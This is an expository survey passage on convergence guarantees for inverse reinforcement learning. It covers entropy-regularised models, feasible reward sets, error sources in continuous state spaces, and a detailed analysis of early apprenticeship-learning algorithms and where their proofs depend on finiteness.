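# Convergence guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning beyond finite state spaces

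## Inverse reinforcement learning and what a convergence guarantee can promise

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes this function as given and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes two uses for IRL: teaching a machine a skill by example, and finding out what a natural system is optimising.

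For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) gives the example of a car merging onto a highway. The driver has to avoid a crash and maintain an adequate speed, among many other things, and no obvious formula combines these into one score. But competent drivers merge all the time, so recordings of them are easy to get.

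A convergence guarantee for an IRL method is a theorem that bounds the error of the method's output, with a bound that shrinks as some quantity grows. Theorems differ greatly in how they define the error and in which quantity must grow, so two results both called "convergence of IRL" may have little in common.

### The forward problem

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition law $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the next state, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For the merging driver, the state might be four real numbers giving the position and speed of her own car and of the nearest car on the motorway. Her actions are to accelerate, hold her speed or brake. The transition law describes where both cars will be half a second later, and it is random because the other driver may do something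 unexpected. The reward reflects how she weighs safety, speed and comfort. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the cars got there.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function $V^\pi$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards from a given state onwards, and its Q-function $Q^\pi$ is the same sum when the first action is fixed in advance:

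$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. A policy is optimal if, in every state, it uses only actions with the highest Q-value. (Some papers drop the discount and fix a horizon, a number of steps $H$ after which the task ends.)

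One more object does a lot of work in the proofs. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair,

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr{}_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a),$$

and the expected return $J(\pi;r)$ is just the average of $r$ under $d^\pi$, divided by $1-\gamma$. So a policy affects its return only through its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward, including a reward nobody has seen.

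### The inverse problem and imitation

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner uses demonstrations, which are trajectories of states and actions from an expert policy $\pi^E$, to find a reward under which $\pi^E$ is optimal. Papers differ in what else the learner has. It may know the transition law, or it may have a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state-action pair. With only a forward model, it has to start from an initial state and take actions to reach the state it wants to sample from. In the offline setting, it has only a fixed log of data.

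Imitation learning is a related problem in which only the policy matters. Its simplest method, behavioural cloning, fits a policy to the recorded state-action pairs by supervised learning, without interacting with the environment. A cloned policy can be adequate for the slip road on which the drivers were recorded. Learning the reward as well is useful because it may carry over to a shorter slip road or a wet surface, where a driver with the same priorities should act differently. The two problems are harder to separate when an IRL algorithm returns both a reward and a policy, as many do, because a theorem about such an algorithm may concern only the policy.

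### The entropy bonus

Exact optimality is an awkward description of human data. If a driver brakes once where she usually accelerates, any reward that strictly favours accelerating there stands refuted. Most of the modern theory therefore assumes an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective for a continuous state space and finitely many actions as

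$$J_\lambda(\pi)=J(\pi;r)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathcal H_\pi(s_t)\Big],\qquad \mathcal H_\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where the entropy $\mathcal H_\pi(s)$ measures how random the policy is in state $s$ and the temperature $\lambda>0$ sets the weight of the bonus.

At a single state the expert now chooses probabilities to maximise $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)Q^*(s,a)+\lambda\mathcal H_\pi(s)$. This function is strictly concave, so it has exactly one maximiser, and setting its derivative to zero (with the probabilities constrained to sum to one) makes $\pi(a\mid s)$ proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\lambda)$. Putting that answer back into the objective gives the soft Bellman equation,

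$$V^*(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q^*(s,a)/\lambda\big),\qquad Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[V^*(s')\big],$$

and the softmax form of the soft-optimal policy,

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\exp\big((Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\lambda\big).$$

Suppose that accelerating, holding and braking have Q-values 2, 1 and 0 at some moment of the merge. At $\lambda=1$ the driver accelerates 67% of the time, holds 24% of the time and brakes 9% of the time. At $\lambda=0.1$ she accelerates more than 99.99% of the time. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the equation turns into the ordinary Bellman equation with its hard maximum.

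Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the soft Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution. If two guesses at $Q$ differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere, their log-sum-exps also differ by at most $\delta$. Averaging over next states cannot increase this difference, and discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation therefore brings any two guesses together at a geometric rate. The argument doesn't depend on the number of states, so it holds for continuous state spaces as well as finite ones. Kang also shows that econometricians have long worked with the same model under the name "dynamic discrete choice". They attribute the randomness to private shocks to the agent's payoffs, which gives the same choice probabilities.

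The softmax form is useful for the inverse problem because it relates choice frequencies to value differences: $Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,b)=\lambda\log\big(\pi^*(a\mid s)/\pi^*(b\mid s)\big)$. The frequencies do not determine how each Q-value divides into immediate reward and future value, so even a perfect record of one expert in one environment is consistent with many rewards.

### Five targets

The least ambitious target is a small performance gap, $J(\pi^E;r^E)-J(\hat\pi;r^E)$, which is the expert's return minus the return of the learner's policy $\hat\pi$, both measured with the expert's own reward $r^E$. Occupancy measures make it possible to bound this gap without knowing $r^E$. If the two policies' occupancy measures give nearly the same average for every reward in a class that contains $r^E$, the gap is small. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,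 guarantee performance close to the expert's in this sense, and they say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward.

A more ambitious guarantee is that the learned policy is close to the expert's. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence or the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' distributions over whole trajectories. If the total reward along a trajectory always lies between 0 and $G$, the performance gap is at most $G$ times the total variation distance between those distributions (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event). A close policy therefore has a small performance gap, but the converse is false. Two drivers may earn the same return even if one always merges ahead of a lorry and the other always merges behind it.

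The remaining targets concern the reward itself, so a theorem has to account for the many rewards that explain the same expert. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) find three responses in the literature: picking one of these rewards by a rule of thumb, adding information until only one is left, and trying to recover all of them.

A reward $\hat r$ is feasible if $J(\pi^E;\hat r)=\max_\pi J(\pi;\hat r)$. Without further conditions, the zero reward is feasible because it makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, but it is useless for planning. Dexter and colleagues exclude it by requiring the expert's action to be strictly better than every alternative in every state. The entropy bonus also excludes it, since a soft-optimal agent with zero reward picks its actions uniformly at random. But the entropy-regularised model has another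 trivial solution. Belomestny and colleagues' characterisation of the compatible rewards implies that $\hat r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi^E(a\mid s)$ is always feasible, because it makes $V^*$ zero and the softmax then returns $\pi^E$. This reward contains no information beyond the expert's policy. In this model, a theorem that guarantees "a reward consistent with the expert" therefore offers more than imitation only to the extent that it specifies which reward.

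The whole feasible set is a more demanding target. Lazzati and colleagues define it as

$$\mathcal R=\{\,r:\;J(\pi^E;r)=\max_\pi J(\pi;r)\,\}$$

and measure the error of an estimated set by the Hausdorff distance. A small Hausdorff distance means that every reward in the true set has a near neighbour in the estimated set, and every reward in the estimated set has one in the true set. Whoever has this set can postpone the choice among its members until later knowledge narrows it.

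The most ambitious target is the expert's own reward. Behaviour in a single environment cannot determine it completely, so a guarantee has to specify a distance and an equivalence between rewards, for instance "up to potential shaping" (a change of reward that leaves optimal policies unchanged). Reward recovery then means that the estimate converges to the right equivalence class in that distance. Some theorems fall just short of this. Belomestny and colleagues prove convergence to a canonical representative, the compatible reward with the smallest mean square under the expert's state-action distribution, and they note that this is a selection from the class. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the distance to the best parameter in their reward class, which exists whether or not the expert was maximising any reward of that form.

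The guarantees are ordered by ambition, but they do not form a chain of implications. The zero reward, for example, is feasible but need not yield a good policy.

### Three sources of error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), split the excess error of a learned function into three parts:

$$\mathcal E=\mathcal E_{\text{app}}+\mathcal E_{\text{est}}+\mathcal E_{\text{opt}}.$$

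Approximation error is how much worse the best function in the chosen family does than the best possible function. Estimation error comes from fitting a finite sample instead of the true distribution. Optimisation error comes from stopping the algorithm before it has found the best fit. A larger family lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error and takes longer to fit. A less exact fit may lower the total error if the time saved is used to process more examples.

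In IRL, estimation error depends on two sources of data, the demonstrations and the samples from the environment. An expert's time usually costs more than a simulator's, so a good theorem treats the two separately. Optimisation is usually nested, because the algorithm has to solve the forward problem at least roughly to evaluate each candidate reward, and errors in this inner solution carry over to the outer one. Approximation error can come from the reward class, the value functions and the policies. If the true reward or the expert's policy lies in the class, the problem is called realizable, or well-specified. If not, the estimate can at best converge to the closest member of the class, however many demonstrations one collects.

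Belomestny and colleagues decompose the error of their computable estimator into four terms. One comes from estimating the expert's policy, one from replacing the transition law with a finite-dimensional projection, one from using the estimated policy instead of the true one in the projected equations, and one from the iterative algorithm that solves those equations.

Each of these parts has its own convergence rate. If the estimation error is of order $n^{-1/2}$ in the number of demonstrations $n$, halving it takes four times as many demonstrations; at order $n^{-1}$, it takes twice as many. A theorem may also cover only one part. For example, it may establish that the gradient of the training objective goes to zero over the iterations, so the algorithm reaches a stationary point, a parameter value at which the gradient is zero. That value may not fit the sample best, and even the best fit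 may be far from the truth.

### Tables and continua

Most of these difficulties shrink in the tabular case, where states and actions are finite and few enough to store one number for each pair. The approximation error is zero because a table can represent any reward. The learner can also visit every state. With $N$ observations of the expert in each state, the observed action frequencies are all simultaneously within order $\sqrt{\log(|S||A|/\delta)/N}$ of the true probabilities, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This follows from a standard concentration inequality for each entry and a union bound over the entries. The learner can estimate the transition law by counting in the same way. The statement "this deterministic policy is optimal" becomes $|S|(|A|-1)$ linear inequalities in the reward, which a linear program can handle.

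Counting fails in a continuous space because the merging driver never meets the same four real numbers twice, so every state in a new trajectory is missing from the data. A grid would make the number of states finite, but as Kang notes, a grid of spacing $h$ over $d$ dimensions has on the order of $h^{-d}$ cells. Cutting each of the driver's four numbers into a hundred intervals gives a hundred million cells, and a second car on the motorway raises that to a trillion. Without a grid, the optimality condition has to hold at uncountably many states. Dexter and colleagues check it on a finite set of points and rely on smoothness to cover the gaps between them, so the theorem has to assume it.

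The other remedy is function approximation, which represents rewards, values or policies by a limited family such as linear combinations of features or neural networks. It can destroy the geometric convergence that the soft Bellman equation otherwise provides. Kang gives a two-state example from ordinary value estimation. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, every reward is zero, and $\gamma=0.99$. The learner approximates the value of state 1 by $\theta$ and that of state 2 by $2\theta$, so $\theta=0$ is exactly right. Each update from state 1 moves $\theta$ towards the discounted value of state 2, $0.99\times2\theta=1.98\theta$, which moves that target further from zero. If 99% of the data come from state 1, the expected change in $\theta$ is about $0.97\theta$ times the step size, and the estimate diverges to infinity from any starting point other than zero. It does not diverge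 if the data contain the states in the proportions in which the process itself visits them. This is why theorems in continuous spaces often include a coverage assumption, which requires the data or the policies used to visit every relevant part of the state space often enough.

When actions are continuous, the total variation distance between deterministic policies doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. Suppose the expert presses the pedal to 41.2% and the copy presses it to 41.3%. Each policy puts all its probability on a different point, so the distance between them is 1, the same as if the copy had braked. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that proofs for discrete actions assume the learner can make this distance small, but a deterministic learner can't do so when actions are continuous. The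 paper also constructs smooth, stable control problems in which any smooth deterministic imitator's execution error is larger than its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the horizon. The data don't show which of two systems the learner is controlling, and a policy that imitates the expert well enough for both destabilises one of them. The result also applies to IRL methods that get no further interaction with the environment. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can escape it, and sufficiently spread-out expert data also remove the problem.

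The entropy bonus avoids the pedal problem only if the expert is assumed to be soft-optimal. Such an expert has a probability density over actions, and two densities can be close. Even so, much of the theory for continuous states keeps the action set finite, including the work of Dexter and colleagues, Belomestny and colleagues, and Kang. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow both the state and action sets to be infinite.

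### A summary to test

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give guarantees for neural-network rewards in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, and they also summarise earlier work. They write that the early convergence results, among which they count Abbeel and Ng's, hold only in the tabular case. Later results under function approximation, for generative adversarial imitation learning (a method that trains a policy against an adversary that adjusts the reward), show that the learned policy is indistinguishable from the expert's in expectation, but do not address recovery of the expert's reward. In terms of the five targets, their summary implies that earlier guarantees covered rewards only in the tabular case, and that those under function approximation covered only policies.

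The summary has some outside support, since more than a year later Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour still described existing IRL results as largely confined to finite state and action spaces. But it describes a gap that its own paper set out to fill, and both of its claims are open to doubt. An early proof would contradict the first claim if it never used the finiteness of the state space. Ng and Russell were already treating linear rewards over potentially infinite state spaces in 2000, though they derived a linear program, not a rate. The summary also omits a 2021 algorithm by Dexter and colleagues that counts against the second claim. The algorithm works on a continuous interval with an unknown transition law and returns, with high probability, a reward under which the expert's policy is strictly optimal.

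## Matching the expert's performance: the first guarantees, 2000 to 2008

Ng and Russell's first algorithm works on a finite state space, and the three papers from 2004 to 2008 that guarantee performance close to the expert's also assume finitely many states. Checking whether any step in the proofs uses the number of states would show whether the guarantees depend on this assumption.

### A linear program for the reward

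*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the transition law and the expert's action in every state. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write out the derivation for a reward that depends only on the state. With $m$ states, the reward is a vector $r$ of $m$ numbers. Relabel the actions so that the expert takes action $a^*$ everywhere, and let $P_a$ be the $m\times m$ matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The expert's values satisfy $v=r+\gamma P_{a^*}v$, so $v=(I-\gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}r$. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to more valuable next states:

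$$(P_{a^*}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}r\;\succeq\;0\qquad\text{for all }a\neq a^*,$$

where $\succeq$ compares the vectors entry by entry. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the inequalities hold strictly if and only if the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

Any constant reward satisfies all of these conditions with equality. To avoid such solutions, Ng and Russell look for the reward that separates the expert's action from the next-best action by the largest total margin, with a penalty that favours rewards equal to zero in most states:

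$$\max_r\;\sum_{i=1}^m\min_{a\ne a^*}\Big[(P_{a^*}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}r\Big]_i-\lambda\lVert r\rVert_1,$$

subject to the inequalities above and to $|r_i|\le r^{\max}$. (Here $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and has nothing to do with the entropy temperature.) A standard rewriting turns this into a linear program.

A small example shows how little the program's solution depends on the true reward. Suppose there are two states and two actions, one leading to state 1 and the other to state 2 from either state, and the expert always chooses the action leading to state 2. The conditions then reduce to $r_2\ge r_1$, and the program maximises $2(r_2-r_1)-\lambda(|r_1|+|r_2|)$. The solution is $r_2=r^{\max}$ and $r_1=-r^{\max}$ for any $\lambda$ below 2, and zero for any $\lambda$ above 2. An expert with rewards $(5,6)$ and an expert with rewards $(0,\,0.01)$ therefore produce the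 same output. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a critical value of $\lambda$ exists in general.

They also ran the program on a 16 × 16 gridworld and supplied the optimal policy in full. The cosine similarity between the recovered reward and the true one was 0.85. The optimal policy they computed from the recovered reward agreed with the expert's in 94% of the states, presumably because the constraints allow ties. That is a good result for a heuristic, but no theorem bounds the distance between the two rewards. What the program does guarantee is a feasible reward, and it uses finiteness at every step, since it has one unknown per state, inverts a matrix and sums over the states. (Dexter and colleagues later used infinite matrices of basis-function coefficients in place of these.)

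The program also works poorly when the expert is not optimal under any single reward. In that case, according to Zhu and colleagues, it is likely to return zero.

### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng dropped the requirement that the expert be optimal, and with it the aim of finding the expert's reward. They assume that the reward is linear, $r^E(s)=w^*\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\phi$ is a known vector of $k$ features with values between 0 and 1 and the unknown weights satisfy $\lVert w^*\rVert_1\le1$. On a motorway the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted sums

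$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big]\in\mathbb R^k,$$

so that $J(\pi;r)=w\cdot\mu(\pi)$ for every linear reward. These $k$ numbers stand in for the whole occupancy measure.

Now suppose that a policy $\tilde\pi$ has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$, in Euclidean distance. Then for every weight vector with $\lVert w\rVert_1\le 1$,

$$\big|J(\pi^E;r)-J(\tilde\pi;r)\big|=\big|w\cdot(\mu_E-\mu(\tilde\pi))\big|\le\lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert\mu_E-\mu(\tilde\pi)\rVert_2\le\epsilon.$$

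The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because $\lVert w\rVert_2\le\lVert w\rVert_1\le1$. This proves the performance guarantee for every such weight vector, including $w^*$, so the learner does not need to know $w^*$. If the true reward is only approximately linear in the features, the guarantee degrades in proportion to the largest approximation error.

It remains to find such a policy. The max-margin version of the algorithm runs as follows:

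1. Take any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weight vector $w$ with $\lVert w\rVert_2\le1$ under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin $t$.
3. If $t\le\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for the reward $w\cdot\phi$, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is a quadratic program, the same one that a support vector machine solves to separate two sets of points. The projection version avoids it by maintaining one point $\bar\mu$, a weighted average of the feature expectations found so far, and using $w=\mu_E-\bar\mu$ as the next weight vector. After the planner returns a policy for that reward, the algorithm moves $\bar\mu$ to the point nearest $\mu_E$ on the line from $\bar\mu$ towards the new policy's feature expectations.

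At the end, the algorithm mixes the policies it has collected. A mixture draws one policy at random before the first step and follows it throughout, so its feature expectations are the weighted average of those of its members. For example, on a motorway with two lanes, one feature for each lane, and $\gamma=0.875$, a driver who always stays in the left lane has feature expectations $(8,0)$, and one who always stays in the right lane has $(0,8)$. The expert is equally likely to be in either lane at each moment, which gives $(4,4)$. If the projection version starts from the left-lane policy, its first weight vector is $(-4,4)$, the planner returns the right-lane policy, and the projection is exactly $(4,4)$. The output mixture selects each of these two policies with probability $1/2$, and neither policy ever changes lane. The mixture earns the expert's return under every linear reward, although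 neither policy behaves like the expert.

### How many iterations and demonstrations

The iteration bound comes from geometry. On the reward $w=\mu_E-\bar\mu$, the planner's policy does at least as well as the expert, so its feature expectations lie on or beyond the plane through $\mu_E$ perpendicular to $w$. All feature expectations lie in a box with sides of length $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the new point can't be too far away either. The line from $\bar\mu$ to the new point therefore has to pass noticeably closer to $\mu_E$ than $\bar\mu$ was. While the distance exceeds $\epsilon$, each iteration multiplies it by at most $\sqrt{k/(k+(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)}$. It starts at no more than $\sqrt k/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

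$$n=O\Big(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\Big)$$

iterations for both versions of the algorithm.

In practice the learner has to estimate $\mu_E$ by averaging over $m$ demonstrated trajectories. Abbeel and Ng apply Hoeffding's inequality to each of the $k$ coordinates and take a union bound. They find that

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

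trajectories are enough for a performance gap of at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. (An average over a few trajectories may not be achievable by any policy. The conference paper proves the achievable case in full and leaves the other to a longer version.)

Their driving experiment had $k=15$ features. If $\gamma=0.99$, returns can be as large as 100, so a tolerance of $\epsilon=5$ is 5% of the maximum. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound is $12{,}000\times\ln 600$, or about 77,000 demonstrations. Estimating $\mu_E$ uses half of the tolerance, so the loop has to run until the distance is 2.5. The shrinking factor above then gives about 242,000 iterations, each of which requires solving a complete planning problem.

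The actual experiment used a single two-minute demonstration for each of five driving styles and ran for 30 iterations, after which the authors picked a policy by inspection. They report that it reproduced each style qualitatively, including one in which the driver hit as many cars as possible. So the theorem's constants are very pessimistic, at least for problems like this one. The theorem is useful for showing how the number of demonstrations needed scales: it grows slightly faster than the number of features and doesn't depend on the number of states.

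### A game against the worst reward

An apprentice that matches the expert's feature expectations does almost as well as the expert, but also almost as badly. In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the upper limit. They let the features range from $-1$ to $1$ and require the weights to be nonnegative and sum to one. A designer who accepts this has declared in advance which features are good. They then treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which the learner picks a mixture of policies $\psi$ and an opponent picks the weights:

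$$v^*=\max_\psi\min_w\; w\cdot\big(\mu(\psi)-\mu_E\big).$$

The value $v^*$ is never negative, because the learner can always do as well as the expert. It is positive if some mixture beats the expert on every feature.

They solve the game with the multiplicative-weights method of Freund and Schapire. All features start with equal weight. In each round, the planner computes the best policy for the current weights $w_t$. The algorithm then reduces the weight of every feature, with larger reductions where that policy scored better relative to the expert, so the features on which the apprentice lags have more influence in the next round. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm outputs an even mixture of all the policies.

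The reason this works takes only a few lines. Write $\mu_t$ for the feature expectations of the policy in round $t$. That policy is the best reply to $w_t$, so $w_t\cdot(\mu_t-\mu_E)\ge v^*$, since the learner can secure $v^*$ against any weights whatever. The method of Freund and Schapire ensures that the average of these payoffs exceeds the average under any fixed $w$ by at most a term of order $\sqrt{\ln k/T}/(1-\gamma)$. Put the two together, and for every admissible $w$

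$$w\cdot(\mu(\psi)-\mu_E)\;\ge\;v^*-O\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}\Big).$$

The number of rounds therefore grows with $\ln k$, compared with $k\ln k$ in the earlier bound. The number of demonstrations also grows only with $\ln k$. Because the weights sum to one, an error in estimating $\mu_E$ changes the estimate of the expert's value by at most the error's largest coordinate, so the learner doesn't have to control the Euclidean length of the whole error vector. Syed and Schapire believe the improvement in the number of demonstrations also applies to the projection algorithm, which would mean it comes from their analysis rather than the new algorithm.

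The table repeats the earlier calculation for both papers, assuming exact planning and untruncated demonstrations. The game version also needs the negative of every feature and one feature that is always zero to cover weights of either sign, and the figures account for these additions.

| Features | Iterations, Abbeel and Ng | Demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng | Iterations, Syed and Schapire | Demonstrations, Syed and Schapire |
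|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 242,000 | 77,000 | 56,000 | 51,000 |
| 1,500 | 35 million | 13 million | 130,000 | 84,000 |

Adding the negative of each feature also forces $v^*$ to zero, and the apprentice goes back to matching the expert. Beating the expert requires knowing the signs of the true weights. Syed and Schapire demonstrated this in a driving simulator with an expert who drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, at 2.23 collisions per second. The projection algorithm reproduced that collision rate, while the game version drove at medium speed and had no collisions. This counts as an improvement because the features encode collisions as bad. If the expert really wanted to hit cars, the true weights were not all nonnegative, the theorem didn't apply, and the apprentice did worse by the expert's own reward. The improvement comes from the designer's prior knowledge, and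 the same algorithm can run without an expert if $\mu_E=0$. In the simulator, that version drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road.

### One linear program over occupancy measures

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, noticed that the same game has a direct solution when the states are few enough to list. Let $x_{sa}$ be the expected discounted number of visits to the pair $(s,a)$, which is the occupancy measure without the factor $1-\gamma$. With $\alpha_s$ for the probability of starting in state $s$, these numbers have to satisfy the Bellman flow constraints,

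$$\sum_a x_{sa}=\alpha_s+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}x_{s'a'}P(s\mid s',a'),\qquad x_{sa}\ge0.$$

In words, the visits to a state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Conversely, every solution is the occupancy measure of the policy $\pi(a\mid s)=x_{sa}/\sum_{a'}x_{sa'}$. Returns are linear in $x$, so finding the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the expert means maximising a number $B$ subject to the flow constraints and to

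$$B\le\sum_{s,a}\phi_i(s,a)\,x_{sa}-\hat\mu_{E,i}\qquad\text{for each feature }i.$$

The solution has the same guarantee as the game algorithm, a return of at least the expert's plus $v^*-O(\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error in the estimate of $\mu_E$. It is also a single policy, whereas the earlier algorithms produce a mixture from which one policy is drawn at random at the start. The flow constraints make it possible to replace such a mixture too. Because they are linear, the average of the occupancy measures of the policies in the mixture also satisfies them, so it is the occupancy measure of one policy with the same return as the mixture.

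On a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 features, the linear program took 11 seconds and the fastest version of the game algorithm took 1,128 seconds. The two methods have the same guarantees, but their results differed in quality. Syed and colleagues trained both on an expert who cared only about speed, then evaluated the results under randomly drawn weights. The game algorithm averaged 9.83, the linear program 8.84 and the expert 8.25. Syed and colleagues suggest that a stronger guarantee may hold for the game algorithm.

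### Where the proofs use finiteness

Zhang and colleagues count all three apprenticeship papers among the results that hold "only in the tabular case". The papers do state their problems for that case, but some of the main bounds they prove also hold outside it.

Abbeel and Ng's proofs do not depend on the number of states. The performance proof compares two vectors in $\mathbb R^k$. The proof of the iteration bound uses projections and a box in $\mathbb R^k$, along with three facts: the features are bounded, the feature expectations of a mixture are averages, and the planner's policy does at least as well as the expert on the current reward. The demonstration bound needs bounded features and independent trajectories. Both bounds therefore hold with the same constants when the state consists of four real numbers, as for the merging driver of the last section, provided that such a planner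 is available.

The argument sketched above uses only that a best reply earns at least $v^*$, which is true by the definition of $v^*$ however many policies there are. Syed and Schapire appear to rely on finiteness more heavily because they number the deterministic policies, which is possible only because a finite MDP has finitely many, and apply von Neumann's minimax theorem to the resulting matrix, but the argument needs neither step. Their extension to an unknown transition law does depend on a finite state space. The learner estimates transitions from the expert's own trajectories, and the number of trajectories needed grows roughly like $|S|^3|A|/\epsilon^3$, so the guarantee is useless when $|S|$ is infinite.

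The linear program has a variable for every state-action pair and a constraint for every state, so no solver can handle it directly in a continuous space. The uniqueness result behind it still holds there. Syed and colleagues invert a finite matrix to show that only one $x$ fits a given policy, but the proof doesn't need the matrix. If two solutions fit the same policy, the total variation of their difference is at most $\gamma$ times itself, so it is zero and the solutions are equal. This argument does not show how to approximate the infinite program.

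### What the planner assumption hides

The bounds that hold in any state space all depend on step 4, in which a planner (or oracle) returns an optimal policy for whatever reward it receives. Abbeel and Ng assume this "for simplicity of exposition" and say that approximate planners pose no special difficulty, which is fair as far as the algebra goes. In Syed and Schapire's detailed analysis, a planning error of $\epsilon_P$ is an additive term in the tolerance, alongside terms for truncated demonstrations, inexact feature expectations and imperfect features.

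But for a continuous problem somebody has to show that $\epsilon_P$ is small, and neither paper does. In their driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng solved a discretised version of the problem. According to Syed and colleagues, each sweep of value iteration, the standard planning method, takes a number of operations proportional to $|S|^2|A|$. On the hundred-million-cell grid of the last section, with three actions, this is $3\times10^{16}$ operations per sweep in the worst case. A sweep takes far fewer if the car can reach only a few cells from any given one, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The outer bounds avoid this growth only because they leave out the planner's computation. Zhang and colleagues make a similar complaint about later methods that nest a planner inside a reward update. These methods, they say, are feasible for tables but need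 a great deal of computation in high dimensions, where function approximation is necessary.

With function approximation, value estimates can diverge even in a two-state example. The planner must also be accurate for every reward the outer loop produces. The outer loop chooses the weights under which the current apprentice falls furthest short of the expert, so these rewards may be strange compared with ones a designer has chosen and tuned. The assumption also includes access to the environment, because both planning and computing each new policy's feature expectations require the transition law or a simulator. The bound on demonstrations does not include any samples drawn from that simulator.

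The proof of the iteration bound only requires the planner's policy to match the expert's performance on the current reward, not to be optimal. Matching the expert could be much easier than finding the best policy when good demonstrations are available. None of the early papers turns this into an algorithm with a guarantee for continuous states.

### Why the expert's reward stays unknown

The weight vectors these algorithms produce reflect how the apprentice differs from the expert, so the last one is not a reliable estimate of $w^*$. In the projection algorithm it is $\mu_E-\bar\mu$, the remaining discrepancy between expert and apprentice. This vector gets shorter as the match improves, and its direction depends on whichever discrepancy is left. In the two-lane example it ends up as $(0,0)$. In the game algorithm, the opponent chooses the weights and concentrates them on the features where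 the apprentice has done worst. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the weight step of the max-margin algorithm as training a classifier to distinguish the expert from every policy found so far, which is more accurate than calling the weights a "reward".

In the driving experiment, one demonstrated style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars. The weights behind the selected policy were 0.81 for the middle lane, −0.28 for the left lane and −0.51 for the right, although nothing in the style distinguishes left from right. Abbeel and Ng find that they generally make intuitive sense, but state that their theory does not guarantee anything about the weights.

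A sharper analysis of the same algorithms would not change this, because they use the data only through $\mu_E$, and experts with different rewards can have the same $\mu_E$. Suppose that merging ahead of a lorry has feature expectations of 8 for speed and 4 for spacing, and merging behind it has 5 and 6. A driver with weights $(0.9,0.1)$ merges ahead, because that scores 7.6 against 5.1. A driver with weights $(0.5,0.5)$ also merges ahead, with 6 against 5.5. An apprentice who merges ahead matches the expert's performance under either reward. On a wet road, the values for merging ahead fall to 7 and 2, while those for merging behind stay the same. The first driver still merges ahead, with 6.5 against 5.1, but the second now merges behind, with 5.5 against 4.5. Both drivers give the same demonstrations on the dry road, so those demonstrations cannot determine which choice the expert would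 make on the wet one.

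## Which rewards behaviour can and cannot tell apart

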